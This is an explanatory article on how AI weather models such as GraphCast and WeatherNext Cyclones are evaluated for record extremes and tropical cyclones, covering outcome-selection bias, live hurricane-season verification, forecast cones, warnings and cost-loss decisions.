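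| Above 150 knots | 2% | 156 knots | −36 knots |

The forecast seems to have a ceiling of 120 knots, although nothing is wrong with it.

HRES was tested on the same selected events and had less bias, but the comparison is uneven. GraphCast and similar models learn to forecast an average of possible outcomes, which damps extremes more than simulating a single outcome, as HRES does. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that HRES forecasts of heat records were warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time. A physics-based model would therefore also look worse on records if its forecasts were averaged.

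### Choosing cases by the forecast

Grouping cases by forecast strength removes this false bias, because the storms forecast at 120 knots in the example do average 120 knots.

Zhang and colleagues did make a check of this kind. They took the cases in which both HRES and the live-data version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues got a different result for wind with the ERA5-trained GraphCast, using a coarser grid of 1.5 degrees and the same reference for both models. These are the typical errors (root-mean-square) in two-day forecasts for 2020:

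| Cases scored | Reference for the error | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 shows a wind record | ERA5 | 1.59 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| ERA5 shows a wind record | Operational analysis | 1.51 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Both models forecast a wind record | ERA5 | 0.90 m/s | 1.11 m/s |
| Both models forecast a wind record | Operational analysis | 1.00 m/s | 0.98 m/s |

HRES has a clear advantage on wind only when cases are selected by their outcome. For temperature, the choice of reference mattered more. On the heat records in ERA5, GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES when measured against ERA5, but a larger one when measured against the operational analysis.

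Scoring only the records that both models forecast leaves out most of the failures of a model with a ceiling on its forecasts, because such a model would rarely forecast a record. Counting how many records each model forecast helps reveal these failures. ERA5 had 2,676 wind records in this sample. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 and GraphCast 1,210. HRES forecast 43% of the records in ERA5, but only 25% of the records it forecast occurred. GraphCast forecast 22% of the records in ERA5, and 62% of the records it forecast occurred.

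FuXi's count fell from 1,096 in two-day forecasts to 38 in ten-day forecasts. A limit set by the training data should already affect the two-day forecasts, so such a steep fall looks more like the blurring that comes with growing uncertainty.

### Scores that count false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the record test for 2022 with several scores in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhang also led the original study. HRES tended to do best when the score covered only records that were observed, and the AI models generally did better when it also counted false alarms. HRES was penalised mostly for false alarms and the AI models mostly for misses. No score is neutral between false alarms and misses. One that the team used penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, which favours cautious models.

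Most of the differences came from poor calibration, which a statistical correction can fix, rather than from an inability to identify when a record was likely. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore recalibrates every forecast in the same way before scoring it. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that, by this measure, single-forecast AI models often contain more information about extremes than HRES does.

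Ensembles allow a more direct test, because an ensemble can give some probability to a record even if its average stays below the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a version of the CRPS that ignores differences below the record. They raise any forecast or observed value below the record to the record itself, then calculate the CRPS as usual. Suppose the record is 20 m/s and four members forecast 16, 19, 22 and 25 m/s, which become 20, 20, 22 and 25. If the wind reaches 24 m/s, the score is 1.33 m/s. If it reaches only 15 m/s, the score is 0.33 m/s because two members forecast a record that didn't occur. Four members at 19 m/s would score 4 m/s if the wind reached 24 m/s and 0 if it reached 15 m/s.

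They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land in 2022, again at 1.5 degrees. Measured against ERA5, all four were better on heat and cold records. Wind was less clear:

- Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 scored 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble on wind records, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.
- Ten days ahead, for winds far beyond the old record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage throughout.
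- On the wind records that did occur, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had errors 31% and 27% larger than ECMWF's ensemble at two days, using the ordinary CRPS. Their better overall scores don't mean that they forecast the actual records better.

"Far beyond" here means by at least two standard deviations, calculated from the cell's maximum for that month in each year. Only 200 cases met that standard, and many probably came from the same storms. The cells are also about 167 km wide, too large to resolve a hurricane's core.

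Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, on a 0.25-degree grid. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles also did better when checked against weather station measurements. At least for heat, these results are evidence against the prediction that ensembles would share the weakness of single forecasts. The study doesn't show whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in the historical record.

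In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 journal papers and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking events. They describe the evidence for this as narrow, and their formal review doesn't include the two ensemble studies, which appeared in October 2026. For wind, there isn't yet strong evidence favoring either physics-based or AI models.

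### Models that learn from best tracks

None of these studies tests a model trained on best tracks. The newer ensembles that Chalumeau and colleagues tested were, like the other models, trained on gridded data, and they placed cyclones well but made their winds too weak. A model such as WeatherNext Cyclones is also trained on the wind speeds recorded in best tracks, so the weakness of storms in ERA5 limits it less.

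The model's forecasts of Hurricane Melissa, which tied the Atlantic wind record, are encouraging, but they don't show that the model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. That data probably included Hurricane Patricia, which had stronger winds in the eastern Pacific in 2015. Forecasting Melissa was therefore similar to the easier of the two tests by Sun and colleagues, in which their model had been trained on equally strong storms from another ocean.

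The correction system AIFS-TC may also be less accurate for record storms. Its decision trees base their predictions on past cases, so they can hardly produce a larger correction than any in their training data. If AIFS underestimates a record storm by more than usual, the corrected wind will probably still be too low.

A hold-out test has given a better result for rain. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the most severe rainstorms from a model that generates possible storms, then gave the model only each storm's initial rainfall and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. Rainstorms are a different problem from cyclones, and the instruction helped, but the result shows that a trained model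 can generate events stronger than any in its training data.

### A workable test

A test for cyclones could combine these methods:

1. Choose a strength limit in the data the model trains on, such as 988 hPa in ERA5. Remove every map with a stronger tropical cyclone, including from any later training on operational analyses. If the model also learns from best tracks, remove those storms there too.
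2. Train comparison versions on the full data, on data with the same number of maps removed at random, and on data without strong storms in one basin. Repeat each several times.
3. Repeat the removal with a second limit, such as 978 hPa.
4. Test every version on the withheld storms and on weaker ones that never passed the limit, so that false alarms count. Start some forecasts before the storm passes the limit and some after.
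5. Plot forecast strength against observed strength, using the same reference for every version. For an ensemble, plot the members as well as their average.

Few real storms will be stronger than those in the training data, but artificial storms could add cases. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting state for Hurricane Fiona of 2022 and produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Their weather model doesn't resolve a hurricane's core, so anyone using such a storm as a reference would first have to check that it is realistic with a finer-resolution, physics-based model.

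Here is what a ceiling would look like for five invented storms:

| Observed pressure | Full training | Nothing below 988 hPa | Nothing below 978 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 hPa | 996 | 996 | 996 |
| 985 hPa | 987 | 988 | 987 |
| 975 hPa | 979 | 984 | 980 |
| 965 hPa | 971 | 983 | 976 |
| 955 hPa | 963 | 983 | 976 |

With full training, the forecasts keep deepening as the real storms do, though they are increasingly too weak. The forecasts in the other two columns level off at different pressures. Because that pressure changes with the limit on the training data, the data must be causing the levelling off. If both columns had levelled off at the same pressure, the grid or the training penalty would be a more likely cause.

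Grouping the same storms by forecast pressure tests whether choosing cases by their outcome could explain the pattern. In the third column, the three storms forecast at 983–984 hPa had an average observed pressure of 965 hPa, so those forecasts were about 18 hPa too weak. Choosing cases by outcome can't produce that error, because these storms were grouped by forecast pressure.

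## Testing in real time during hurricane seasons

Researchers who test a model on past storms already know which storms formed and how strong they became. That knowledge can influence which storms they choose and how they set up the tracker, and the model's starting state can include observations made after the forecast's start time. In a live test, the developers issue each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, and the model starts from whatever observations have arrived. Nobody can drop a storm because its forecast was poor, and a run that fails or arrives too late is no use to a forecaster.

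Live forecasting is harder as a result. When *Nature* published the paper on WeatherNext Cyclones by Alet and colleagues in August 2026, it also released the referees' reports. One referee had independently evaluated the model's live forecasts and found that live forecasting was much harder than the standard tests, but that the model still gave better probabilities of intensity and rapid intensification than existing models.

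Testing during a live season also records the effects of faults that developers later fix. WeatherNext Cyclones went live on 12 June 2025 with a tracker that estimated a storm's wind by averaging the model's output around the centre, which blurred the values. On 25 September, the developers replaced it with one that uses the value at the centre. Alet and colleagues later compared the two trackers on the same 2025 forecasts. The new one gave noticeably better intensities and much better estimates of how far the strong winds extended. A test on past storms would normally use only the new tracker, even though forecasters had the old one for most of the summer.

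### Early and late guidance

The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours, and forecasters have about three hours to write each one. The forecast that starts from conditions at 12:00 UTC comes out at 15:00. The 12:00 run of GFS, the main US physics-based model, isn't ready until about 16:00, so forecasters can't use it for that forecast. The center calls a model early if its output arrives in time and late if it doesn't.

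Cangialosi and colleagues describe how the center turns a late forecast into an early one:

1. Take the model's previous run, which started at 06:00.
2. Compare its six-hour forecast, which is for 12:00, with the storm's observed position and wind at 12:00.
3. Shift the forecast so that it matches the observed storm at 12:00.
4. Count lead times from 12:00, so that the old run's 54-hour forecast becomes a 48-hour forecast.

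Suppose the 06:00 run puts the storm 30 km too far west at 12:00. The correction moves the rest of the track 30 km east and adjusts the winds in the same way. If the 06:00 run is missing, the center can use the 00:00 run instead, and it doesn't separate the two in its scores. An error listed at 48 hours can therefore come from a forecast that the model started 54 or 60 hours before the time being checked.

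Google DeepMind's ensemble mean appears in the center's tables as GDMI, and the I stands for "interpolated", the center's word for a shifted forecast.

Delays also affect comparisons between models. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble usually arrives too late for forecasters to use a run that is six hours old, so they use one that is 12 hours old. Alet and colleagues applied the six-hour delay to it in their tests anyway, which slightly favors ECMWF.

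The official forecast depends partly on the models. In 2025, forecasters could look at GDMI before writing the official forecast, so a small difference between the two may partly mean that they followed GDMI.

### Tracks in 2025

These are the average track errors from the center's 2025 verification, in nautical miles. Within each basin, the center scored every model on the same forecasts.

| Lead time | Atlantic forecasts | GDMI | Official | Eastern Pacific forecasts | GDMI | Official |
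|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 170 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 157 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| 48 hours | 135 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 116 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| 72 hours | 103 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| 96 hours | 78 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 66 | 56.7 | 77.8 |
| 120 hours | 59 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 49 | 87.3 | 111.9 |

At 48 hours in the Atlantic, GDMI's track error was 41.4 nautical miles (77 km), 16% smaller than the official forecast's 49.2 (91 km). At 120 hours the official forecast had the smaller error, 168.5 nautical miles (312 km) against 173.1 (321 km), but a 9 km difference over 59 forecasts is weak evidence that it was more accurate. In the eastern Pacific the two errors were about the same at 24 hours, and GDMI's was smaller at later lead times. At 96 hours it was 56.7 nautical miles (105 km), 27% smaller than the official forecast's 77.8 (144 km).

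GDMI's advantage faded with lead time in one basin and grew in the other. One season has too few storms to show whether this difference has a physical cause. The comparison covers about 11 named storms in the Atlantic and 13 in the eastern Pacific, and one or two difficult storms can dominate a five-day average. Imelda may have been one such storm in the Atlantic. Reinhart reports that Imelda's early long-range forecasts split into two groups, partly because Hurricane Humberto was so close.

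GDMI had the smallest track error of any model in the Atlantic table out to 96 hours, and in the eastern Pacific from 48 hours on. At 120 hours in the Atlantic, ECMWF's physics-based model had about the same error as GDMI, at 174.5 nautical miles, while GFS had an error of 362.3. HCCA, a weighted combination of several models' forecasts that also corrects for their known biases, had the smallest error at that lead time, at 162.4.

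The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because GDMI was not yet available. The average error of all 148 official 48-hour forecasts for the Atlantic was 53.4 nautical miles. Comparing GDMI with that average, instead of the official average for the same forecasts, would have widened its lead from 7.8 to 12.0 nautical miles.

GDMI was the only AI weather model in these tables, so the results are evidence about that system and not about AI models in general. Cangialosi and colleagues mention that forecasts from some AI models did not reliably arrive on time in 2025.

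### Intensity in 2025

The center's official forecasts give maximum wind but not central pressure, so this live test contains no pressure errors. These are the mean absolute errors in wind, in knots:

| Lead time | Atlantic forecasts | GDMI | Official | Eastern Pacific forecasts | GDMI | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 174 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 157 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| 48 hours | 137 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 116 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
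| 72 hours | 104 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 87 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| 96 hours | 78 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 66 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| 120 hours | 59 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 49 | 16.7 | 14.2 |

GDMI and the official forecast were about equally good in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast did better than GDMI at every lead time, as did HAFS-A, one of NOAA's regional hurricane models, at 96 and 120 hours. The old tracker may partly explain GDMI's weaker results there, since many of that basin's storms formed before the September upgrade.

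Even so, these errors are remarkably low for a model with 28 km grid cells. In 48-hour forecasts for the Atlantic, ECMWF's physics-based model had an error of 24.3 knots, nearly twice GDMI's and slightly worse than a baseline that uses only climatology and persistence.

The eastern Pacific results also show that a model can be better than others at forecasting track but worse at forecasting intensity. In reply to a referee, Alet and colleagues compared the track and wind errors in their model's forecasts for one, three, five and seven days ahead. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.10, so a forecaster could infer almost nothing about a forecast's wind error from the accuracy of its track.

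The intensity of Atlantic storms was unusually hard to forecast in 2025. Storms intensified rapidly 23 times, and these cases made up about 10% of all forecasts. At 120 hours, the climatology-and-persistence baseline had an error 90% larger than its average for the previous five years, and the official forecast error was 50% larger. Comparing GDMI's 2025 errors with another model's errors from a quieter year would therefore be biased against GDMI.

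### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa was the season's hardest test. Its winds increased by 55 knots in 24 hours and by 105 knots in 72, and its track was uncertain too. According to Reinhart, GDMI had the best track forecasts of any individual model by a wide margin, and was about as good as or slightly better than the official forecast, whose average five-day error was about half the 2020–2024 average.

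The forecasters' official wind forecasts had smaller errors than all the model guidance out to 96 hours. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the center predicted that it would reach western Jamaica as a 125-knot hurricane. It came ashore at 160 knots, 35 knots stronger than forecast, but the center had correctly predicted that it would hit as a major hurricane.

Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the center make a historic forecast. That is plausible, since most of the ensemble's members had predicted Category 5 and forecasters were reading their output. But the scores don't show how much of the forecast's success was due to the model rather than the forecasters' judgement. They are also scores for the ensemble's mean, which don't test its probabilities. If 40 members forecast 145 knots and 10 forecast 90, the ensemble gives an 80% chance of Category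 5, but the mean is 134 knots, just below that category.

### Preliminary results from 2026

The 2026 season ended on 30 November, and final scores are probably some months away, since the center published its 2025 verification at the end of March. The most detailed results come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports them:

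- GDMI had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model, and at five days its error was as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's.
- On intensity, GDMI was about level with the official forecast. HCCA was the best.
- Franklin's figures include neither ECMWF's physics-based model nor its AI model. (ECMWF introduced its intensity correction, AIFS-TC, only in August.)

These figures are preliminary, and the sample is lopsided. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a very strong El Niño, a quiet Atlantic and a busy Pacific. CBS News' *The Atlantic Ocean just broke a 60-year record for the longest stretch* (2026) reported that by mid-September the Atlantic had gone longer without a hurricane than at any time in 60 years. Its first hurricane did not form until October, so Franklin's results contain no Atlantic hurricanes. The 30% lead at five days looks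 much like GDMI's lead in the eastern Pacific in 2025, and is weak evidence that the model has improved in the Atlantic, where it had no lead at that range.

Google DeepMind has also changed the system behind the label, enlarging the ensemble and, in October 2025, putting an updated model, WeatherNext 2, into operation.

GDMI had by far the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in early September. But its forecasts jumped back and forth from run to run, a weakness that average error doesn't measure. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it had settled on the right track sooner. If one model's successive forecasts miss a town by 50 km, alternating between left and right, and another's always miss by 60 km to the right, the first model has the smaller average error. But anyone using it to plan an evacuation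 would see the threat move 100 km every six hours.

Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, made landfall near Destin, Florida, in early October as a Category 2 storm. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first sent it towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Not all other AI models matched DeepMind's, and Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes comparisons by the weather company HurriLab. Isaias is only one storm, and it attracted attention partly because the AI forecast was right.

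### A second target besides weak storms

WeatherNext Cyclones trains on gridded weather and best tracks together. A best track is a short table of numbers, so Alet and colleagues first convert it into maps:

1. One map marks where a cyclone is, with a smooth bump around its centre.
2. Other maps hold the storm's maximum wind, central pressure and wind extent. They have values only close to the centre and are blank everywhere else.
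3. At each six-hour step, the network predicts these maps along with the weather. Training penalises differences from the best track, but ignores the blank areas.
4. The tracker finds the bumps, joins them into a track, and reads off the wind and pressure at each centre.

Only the weather maps go into the next step, so the predicted wind and pressure values never influence the later weather.

The invented typhoon has a real central pressure of 920 hPa, but 955 hPa in ERA5. The weather map is still trained on ERA5 to show 955 hPa, while the separate pressure output is trained to predict 920 hPa. The model can therefore learn that a blurred low of a certain shape, in certain surroundings, usually means a very intense storm.

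A network trained on best tracks alone would have fewer than 5,000 storms to learn from. The developers therefore train first on ERA5, then add the best tracks, and finally replace ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analyses. The best tracks come from US agencies, so the definition of wind is the same worldwide, but the values are much less certain where no aircraft fly.

Alet and colleagues used storms from 2023 to compare the model with a version trained only on weather maps, running a conventional tracker on the maps from both. Adding best tracks to the training slightly reduced track errors from about five days on, but hardly changed the intensity estimated from central pressure on the maps. The extra training had therefore not made the mapped storms much more realistic. Intensity forecasts improved clearly when the team used the model's separate wind output instead.

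### What a day of lead time means

The main test covers storms worldwide from 2023 and 2024. To imitate live use, the developers retrained the model for each year on data through the previous December. They added 2025 for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific only, because the best tracks elsewhere were still provisional.

Google DeepMind's reported gain of more than a day is an average over track, intensity and wind extent. Alet and colleagues also give separate gains for track and maximum wind in 2023–2024, each measured at a chosen size of error:

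| Quantity | Compared with | Chosen error | Gain in lead time | Rival's own gain over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 300 km | 27 hours | 22 hours |
| Maximum wind | HWRF, an older US regional model | 15 knots | 40 hours | 31 hours |

The 40-hour figure comes from a comparison with HWRF, which newer regional models have replaced. Against HAFS, one of those replacements, WeatherNext Cyclones still had better intensity forecasts on average, but the results were more mixed. Both gains also depend on the error chosen.

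The live results from 2025 offer a rough check. GDMI's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the two-day error of 65.2 for ECMWF's physics-based model, which is a gain of about a day. At five days the two models were level. GDMI's gain over the official forecast was smaller, about 12 hours, because its 48-hour error of 41.4 nautical miles was close to the official 36-hour error of 41.9.

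Part of GDMI's advantage over a single forecast comes from averaging, which partly cancels the members' random errors. One referee objected to comparing an ensemble mean with single forecasts for this reason. The researchers replied that forecasters routinely use ensemble means this way, and that the study's probability scores compare whole ensembles with each other. The objection doesn't apply to the 27-hour gain on track, which comes from comparing two ensemble means.

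### The objection about cautious systems

For its main track and intensity scores, the *Nature* paper follows the hurricane center's rule and counts a forecast only if every model in the comparison predicts the storm. A referee objected that this gives "a very incomplete picture" and strongly favours cautious systems, which miss many storms but are very accurate on the few they predict. The referee asked for each model's hit rate.

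The paper's definition of an ensemble mean adds to the concern because it leaves out members that have lost the storm. The mean exists only while at least 30% of members still contain the storm. If 15 of 50 members still contain it, the forecast wind is the average of those 15.

Alet and colleagues agreed that these scores alone could favour an overly cautious system. They pointed to a second set of scores that includes every storm in the best-track archive and doesn't require the other models to predict it. These scores measure relative economic value, which is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a real forecast achieves:

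value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

Suppose protecting a site costs 1 unit, an unprotected strike costs 10, and 50 of 1,000 cases are strikes. Without a forecast, the cheapest policy is never to protect, which costs 500. A perfect forecast would reduce the cost to 50, saving 450. A model that forecasts strikes cautiously, with 20 hits, 30 misses and no false alarms, costs 320. It saves 180 of the possible 450, so its value is 0.40. A model that forecasts strikes more readily, with 40 hits, 10 misses and 60 false alarms, costs 200 and has a value of 0.67. It scores higher because a missed strike costs ten times as much as a false alarm. On this measure, WeatherNext Cyclones did substantially better than ECMWF's ensemble at many lead times.

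The reply answers most, but not all, of the objection. For each ratio of cost to loss, the reported value is the one at whichever probability threshold turned out best, which real users don't know in advance. A model that gives a 20% chance to storms that strike 60% of the time can still score well if users are assumed to act at 20%.

The paper reports no hit rates because regional models such as HAFS don't run for every storm, so a run that never took place would count as a miss. That is a fair reason to omit hit rates for HAFS, but not for ECMWF's ensemble or GenCast, which cover the whole globe.

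Other evidence suggests that caution does not explain the model's good scores. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, which uses the same basic design, kept storms in more of its members than ECMWF's ensemble did. In the 2025 season, the hurricane center had 148 official Atlantic forecasts to score at 48 hours and 64 at 120 hours. GDMI had forecasts for at least 135 and 59 of them, more than 90% in both cases, even though the totals include two storms that came before it was available.

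## Judging whether the scores support early warnings

A port manager deciding whether to close the port needs to know how likely dangerous wind is there and how soon it could start. People on a low coast need the same information about storm surge, the seawater that a storm's wind pushes ashore, and people in a steep valley need it about rain. Forecast users can't read the likelihood or timing of these hazards directly from a model's mean track or pressure error, even when that error is very small.

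### Watches, warnings and arrival times

In the United States, a hurricane watch means hurricane conditions are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning means forecasters expect them. According to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks*, the National Hurricane Center issues a watch 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds (34 knots, or 63 km/h) and a warning 36 hours before. It times both by these weaker winds because preparing for a hurricane may be unsafe once they begin.

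Winds of 34 knots usually arrive well before the centre of the storm. If they extend 250 km ahead of a storm moving at 20 km/h, they arrive 12.5 hours before the centre. The warning then comes about 48 hours before the centre arrives and the watch about 60 hours before, so the track errors at 48 and 60 hours matter most. Errors in the storm's size matter too. If the winds actually extend 350 km, they arrive five hours earlier than forecast, even if the forecast track and central pressure are perfect.

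The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Graphical Product Descriptions* describes two maps of when 34-knot winds could arrive. One shows the earliest reasonable arrival time, before which there is at most a 10% chance that the winds begin. The other shows the most likely arrival time, with the winds equally likely to begin before or after it. If 100 equally likely forecasts all bring the winds to a town, 10 of them before hour 30 and 50 before hour 42, the earliest reasonable arrival time is hour 30 and the most likely is hour 42. A hospital that has to move patients should finish by hour 30. A mean timing error wouldn't help it choose that hour, because the choice depends on the earliest tenth of the arrivals.

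People sometimes need notice before a cyclone has formed. Since 2025, the National Hurricane Center has been able to start issuing forecasts for a threatening disturbance up to 72 hours before the expected arrival of storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds on land, according to its *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*.

### What the forecast cone shows

The best-known hurricane graphic is the cone, which shows the probable path of the storm's centre. The center places an imaginary circle around each forecast position and draws a line around all the circles. It makes each circle large enough to contain two-thirds of its own track errors from the previous five years. These are some of the radii for 2026:

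| Lead time | Atlantic | Eastern and central Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 39 nautical miles (72 km) | 37 nautical miles (69 km) |
| 48 hours | 62 nautical miles (115 km) | 56 nautical miles (104 km) |
| 72 hours | 95 nautical miles (176 km) | 78 nautical miles (144 km) |
| 96 hours | 134 nautical miles (248 km) | 106 nautical miles (196 km) |
| 120 hours | 200 nautical miles (370 km) | 138 nautical miles (256 km) |

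The centre should therefore fall outside its circle about a third of the time. PreventionWeb points out that the width comes from past seasons and doesn't depend on how predictable the present storm is. A storm whose ensemble members split into two groups gets the same circles as one whose members all agree.

The cone also doesn't show the storm's size. Suppose a town lies 200 km from the forecast track of an Atlantic hurricane at 48 hours. It is outside the 115 km circle, but if 34-knot winds extend 300 km from the centre, they will reach the town even if the track forecast is perfect. Most of the Atlantic circles shrank by 4–8% between 2025 and 2026 because track forecasts had improved. For a storm of the same size, a smaller cone leaves more of the dangerous wind outside it.

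In 2026 the center began testing a cone made of ellipses, with separate allowances for along-track and cross-track error. Each ellipse should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. Users can better judge whether a storm might come early or pass to one side, but the cone still covers only the storm's centre. Both cones are based on the errors of official forecasts, so neither applies to an AI model's track, which would need a cone based on that model's own errors.

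To support local decisions, the center publishes the probability of winds reaching 34, 50 and 64 knots at specific places. It calculates these probabilities from the official forecasts of track, strength and size and the usual errors in each.

### How a weak bias causes missed warnings

Suppose a port closes when the forecast wind there reaches 64 knots, the start of hurricane force. Two models forecast the same eight invented storms and predict identical tracks for each, but model B's winds are always 10 knots weaker than model A's.

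| Storm | Track error, both models | Observed wind at the port | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 km | 95 knots | 92: hit | 82: hit |
| 2 | 60 km | 80 knots | 78: hit | 68: hit |
| 3 | 50 km | 72 knots | 70: hit | 60: miss |
| 4 | 30 km | 68 knots | 71: hit | 61: miss |
| 5 | 80 km | 66 knots | 67: hit | 57: miss |
| 6 | 70 km | 58 knots | 66: false alarm | 56: correctly below |
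| 7 | 40 km | 50 knots | 52: correctly below | 42: correctly below |
| 8 | 30 km | 45 knots | 38: correctly below | 28: correctly below |

Both models have a mean track error of 50 km. Model A predicts all five hurricane-force storms and raises one false alarm. Model B predicts only two of the five but raises no false alarms, so anyone who looked only at false alarms would prefer it.

If the port knew about the bias, it could close at a forecast of 54 knots from model B and get the same results as with model A. Real biases are larger and less regular. FuXi's maximum winds, for example, were about 33 knots too weak on average in the test by Liu and colleagues, with a root-mean-square error of 42 knots. Adding 33 knots to every forecast would still leave a typical error of about 25 knots. (These figures are for the strongest wind anywhere in the storm. At a port, errors in position and size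 also affect the wind.)

### When a small chance is enough to act

Whether a given probability justifies action depends on what the action costs and what it would save. If protecting a site costs C, and protection would prevent a loss of L when the storm strikes, the site should act when

probability × L > C

or

probability > C / L

L includes only the loss that closing the port would prevent. If a hurricane would do $10 million of damage and closing would prevent $2 million of it, L is $2 million. If closing costs $200,000, the port should close whenever the chance of hurricane-force wind is above 10%. A site that could save $4 million for the same cost should act above 5%. The hurricane center likewise warns that chances of 5–10% can matter a great deal.

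A single forecast is therefore a poor basis for this decision. If a model's errors are equally likely in either direction, waiting until it forecasts 64 knots means waiting for a probability of about 50%, far above the port's 10% threshold. If the best forecast is 55 knots and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 knots, the chance of at least 64 knots is 27%. An uncorrected 10-knot weak bias would lower the forecast to 45 knots and make that chance appear to be only 10%, so a site that should act at 20% would wrongly do nothing.

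The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Take 100 occasions on which a model gives an 8% chance of hurricane-force wind at the port:

| What actually happens | Avoidable loss if the port stays open | Cost of closing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 strikes in 100 | $16 million | $20 million |
| 20 strikes in 100 | $40 million | $20 million |

In the first row, the port is right to stay open. In the second, it stays open under the same rule and with the same forecasts, but loses twice as much as closing would have cost.

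A good position score doesn't guarantee calibrated wind probabilities. The AI ensembles that Chalumeau and colleagues tested on 2025 storms predicted cyclone positions well, but their winds were too weak and varied too little between members, so their raw probabilities of hurricane-force wind would probably be too low near a storm's core. A statistical correction can help, but it needs many past cases. A single port may experience hurricane-force wind only once in decades, so researchers would have to combine cases from many similar sites.

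The cost–loss rule requires a monetary value for every outcome, which is hard to assign to lives. It also treats each decision separately, although people may respond less to a warning after several false alarms.

### Storms that have not formed yet

Most track tests, including TCBench by Gomez and colleagues, start from a storm that already exists, so a good score doesn't show whether a model can predict that a storm will form.

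In *Comparative evaluation of data-driven weather forecast models performance*, Ho, Leung and colleagues (2026) found that AI models generally forecast storm formation in the western North Pacific in 2024 better than ECMWF's physics-based IFS did.

Typhoon Danas, which became a tropical storm on 5 July 2025, shows how an early signal can help. *Promoting Technical Exchange of AI Applications in Tropical Cyclone Analysis and Forecasting*, a report by the Typhoon Committee, a group of Asian and Pacific weather services, compares successive forecasts of the storm. On 30 June, most physics-based and AI models already predicted that a storm would form. The physics-based models predicted a track across the western North Pacific, while the AI models correctly predicted one into the South China Sea, though too far towards western Guangdong. A day later, most AI models also predicted the storm's sharp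 turn towards Taiwan. The physics-based models came closer to the real track on 2 and 3 July.

Danas is a single case, so it can't show how often the same models predict storms that never form. Counting those false alarms is difficult because the reference data can also contain storms that never formed. A poster published by ECMWF (2025) lists the storms that a tracker found forming in ERA5 in the western Pacific in 2020. Of the first four, one matched a recorded storm, Nuri, at a distance of 241 km, and the other three matched none.

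The hurricane center's check of its own formation forecasts is a good model for such a test. Every six hours, forecasters give each disturbance a chance of becoming a cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues grouped 664 Atlantic forecasts from 2025 by probability and counted how many of the disturbances developed. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day forecasts, disturbances given a 10–30% chance became cyclones more often than forecast. The test includes disturbances that never developed, so forecasters who raise the alarm too often score worse. The Typhoon Committee's experts have proposed checking AI models' formation forecasts as well.

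### Wind away from the centre

The extent of a storm's strong winds is harder to check than the position of its centre. Cangialosi and colleagues write that data are often insufficient to check it fully across much of the Atlantic, even though aircraft fly into many storms there. Elsewhere, the reference data are probably even weaker.

Weng and Gori (2025) examined the size and structure of storms in Pangu-Weather and Aurora in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*. They simulated roughly 200 storms from outside the models' training periods, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*. The storms occurred in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific between 2020 and 2025, and the study used ERA5 as the reference.

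Aurora and Pangu-Weather both reproduced where storms travelled, how fast they moved and how large their outer circulations were. Aurora's central pressures and maximum winds were closer to ERA5's than Pangu-Weather's were. But both models put the strongest winds too far from the centre, especially in the most extreme storms.

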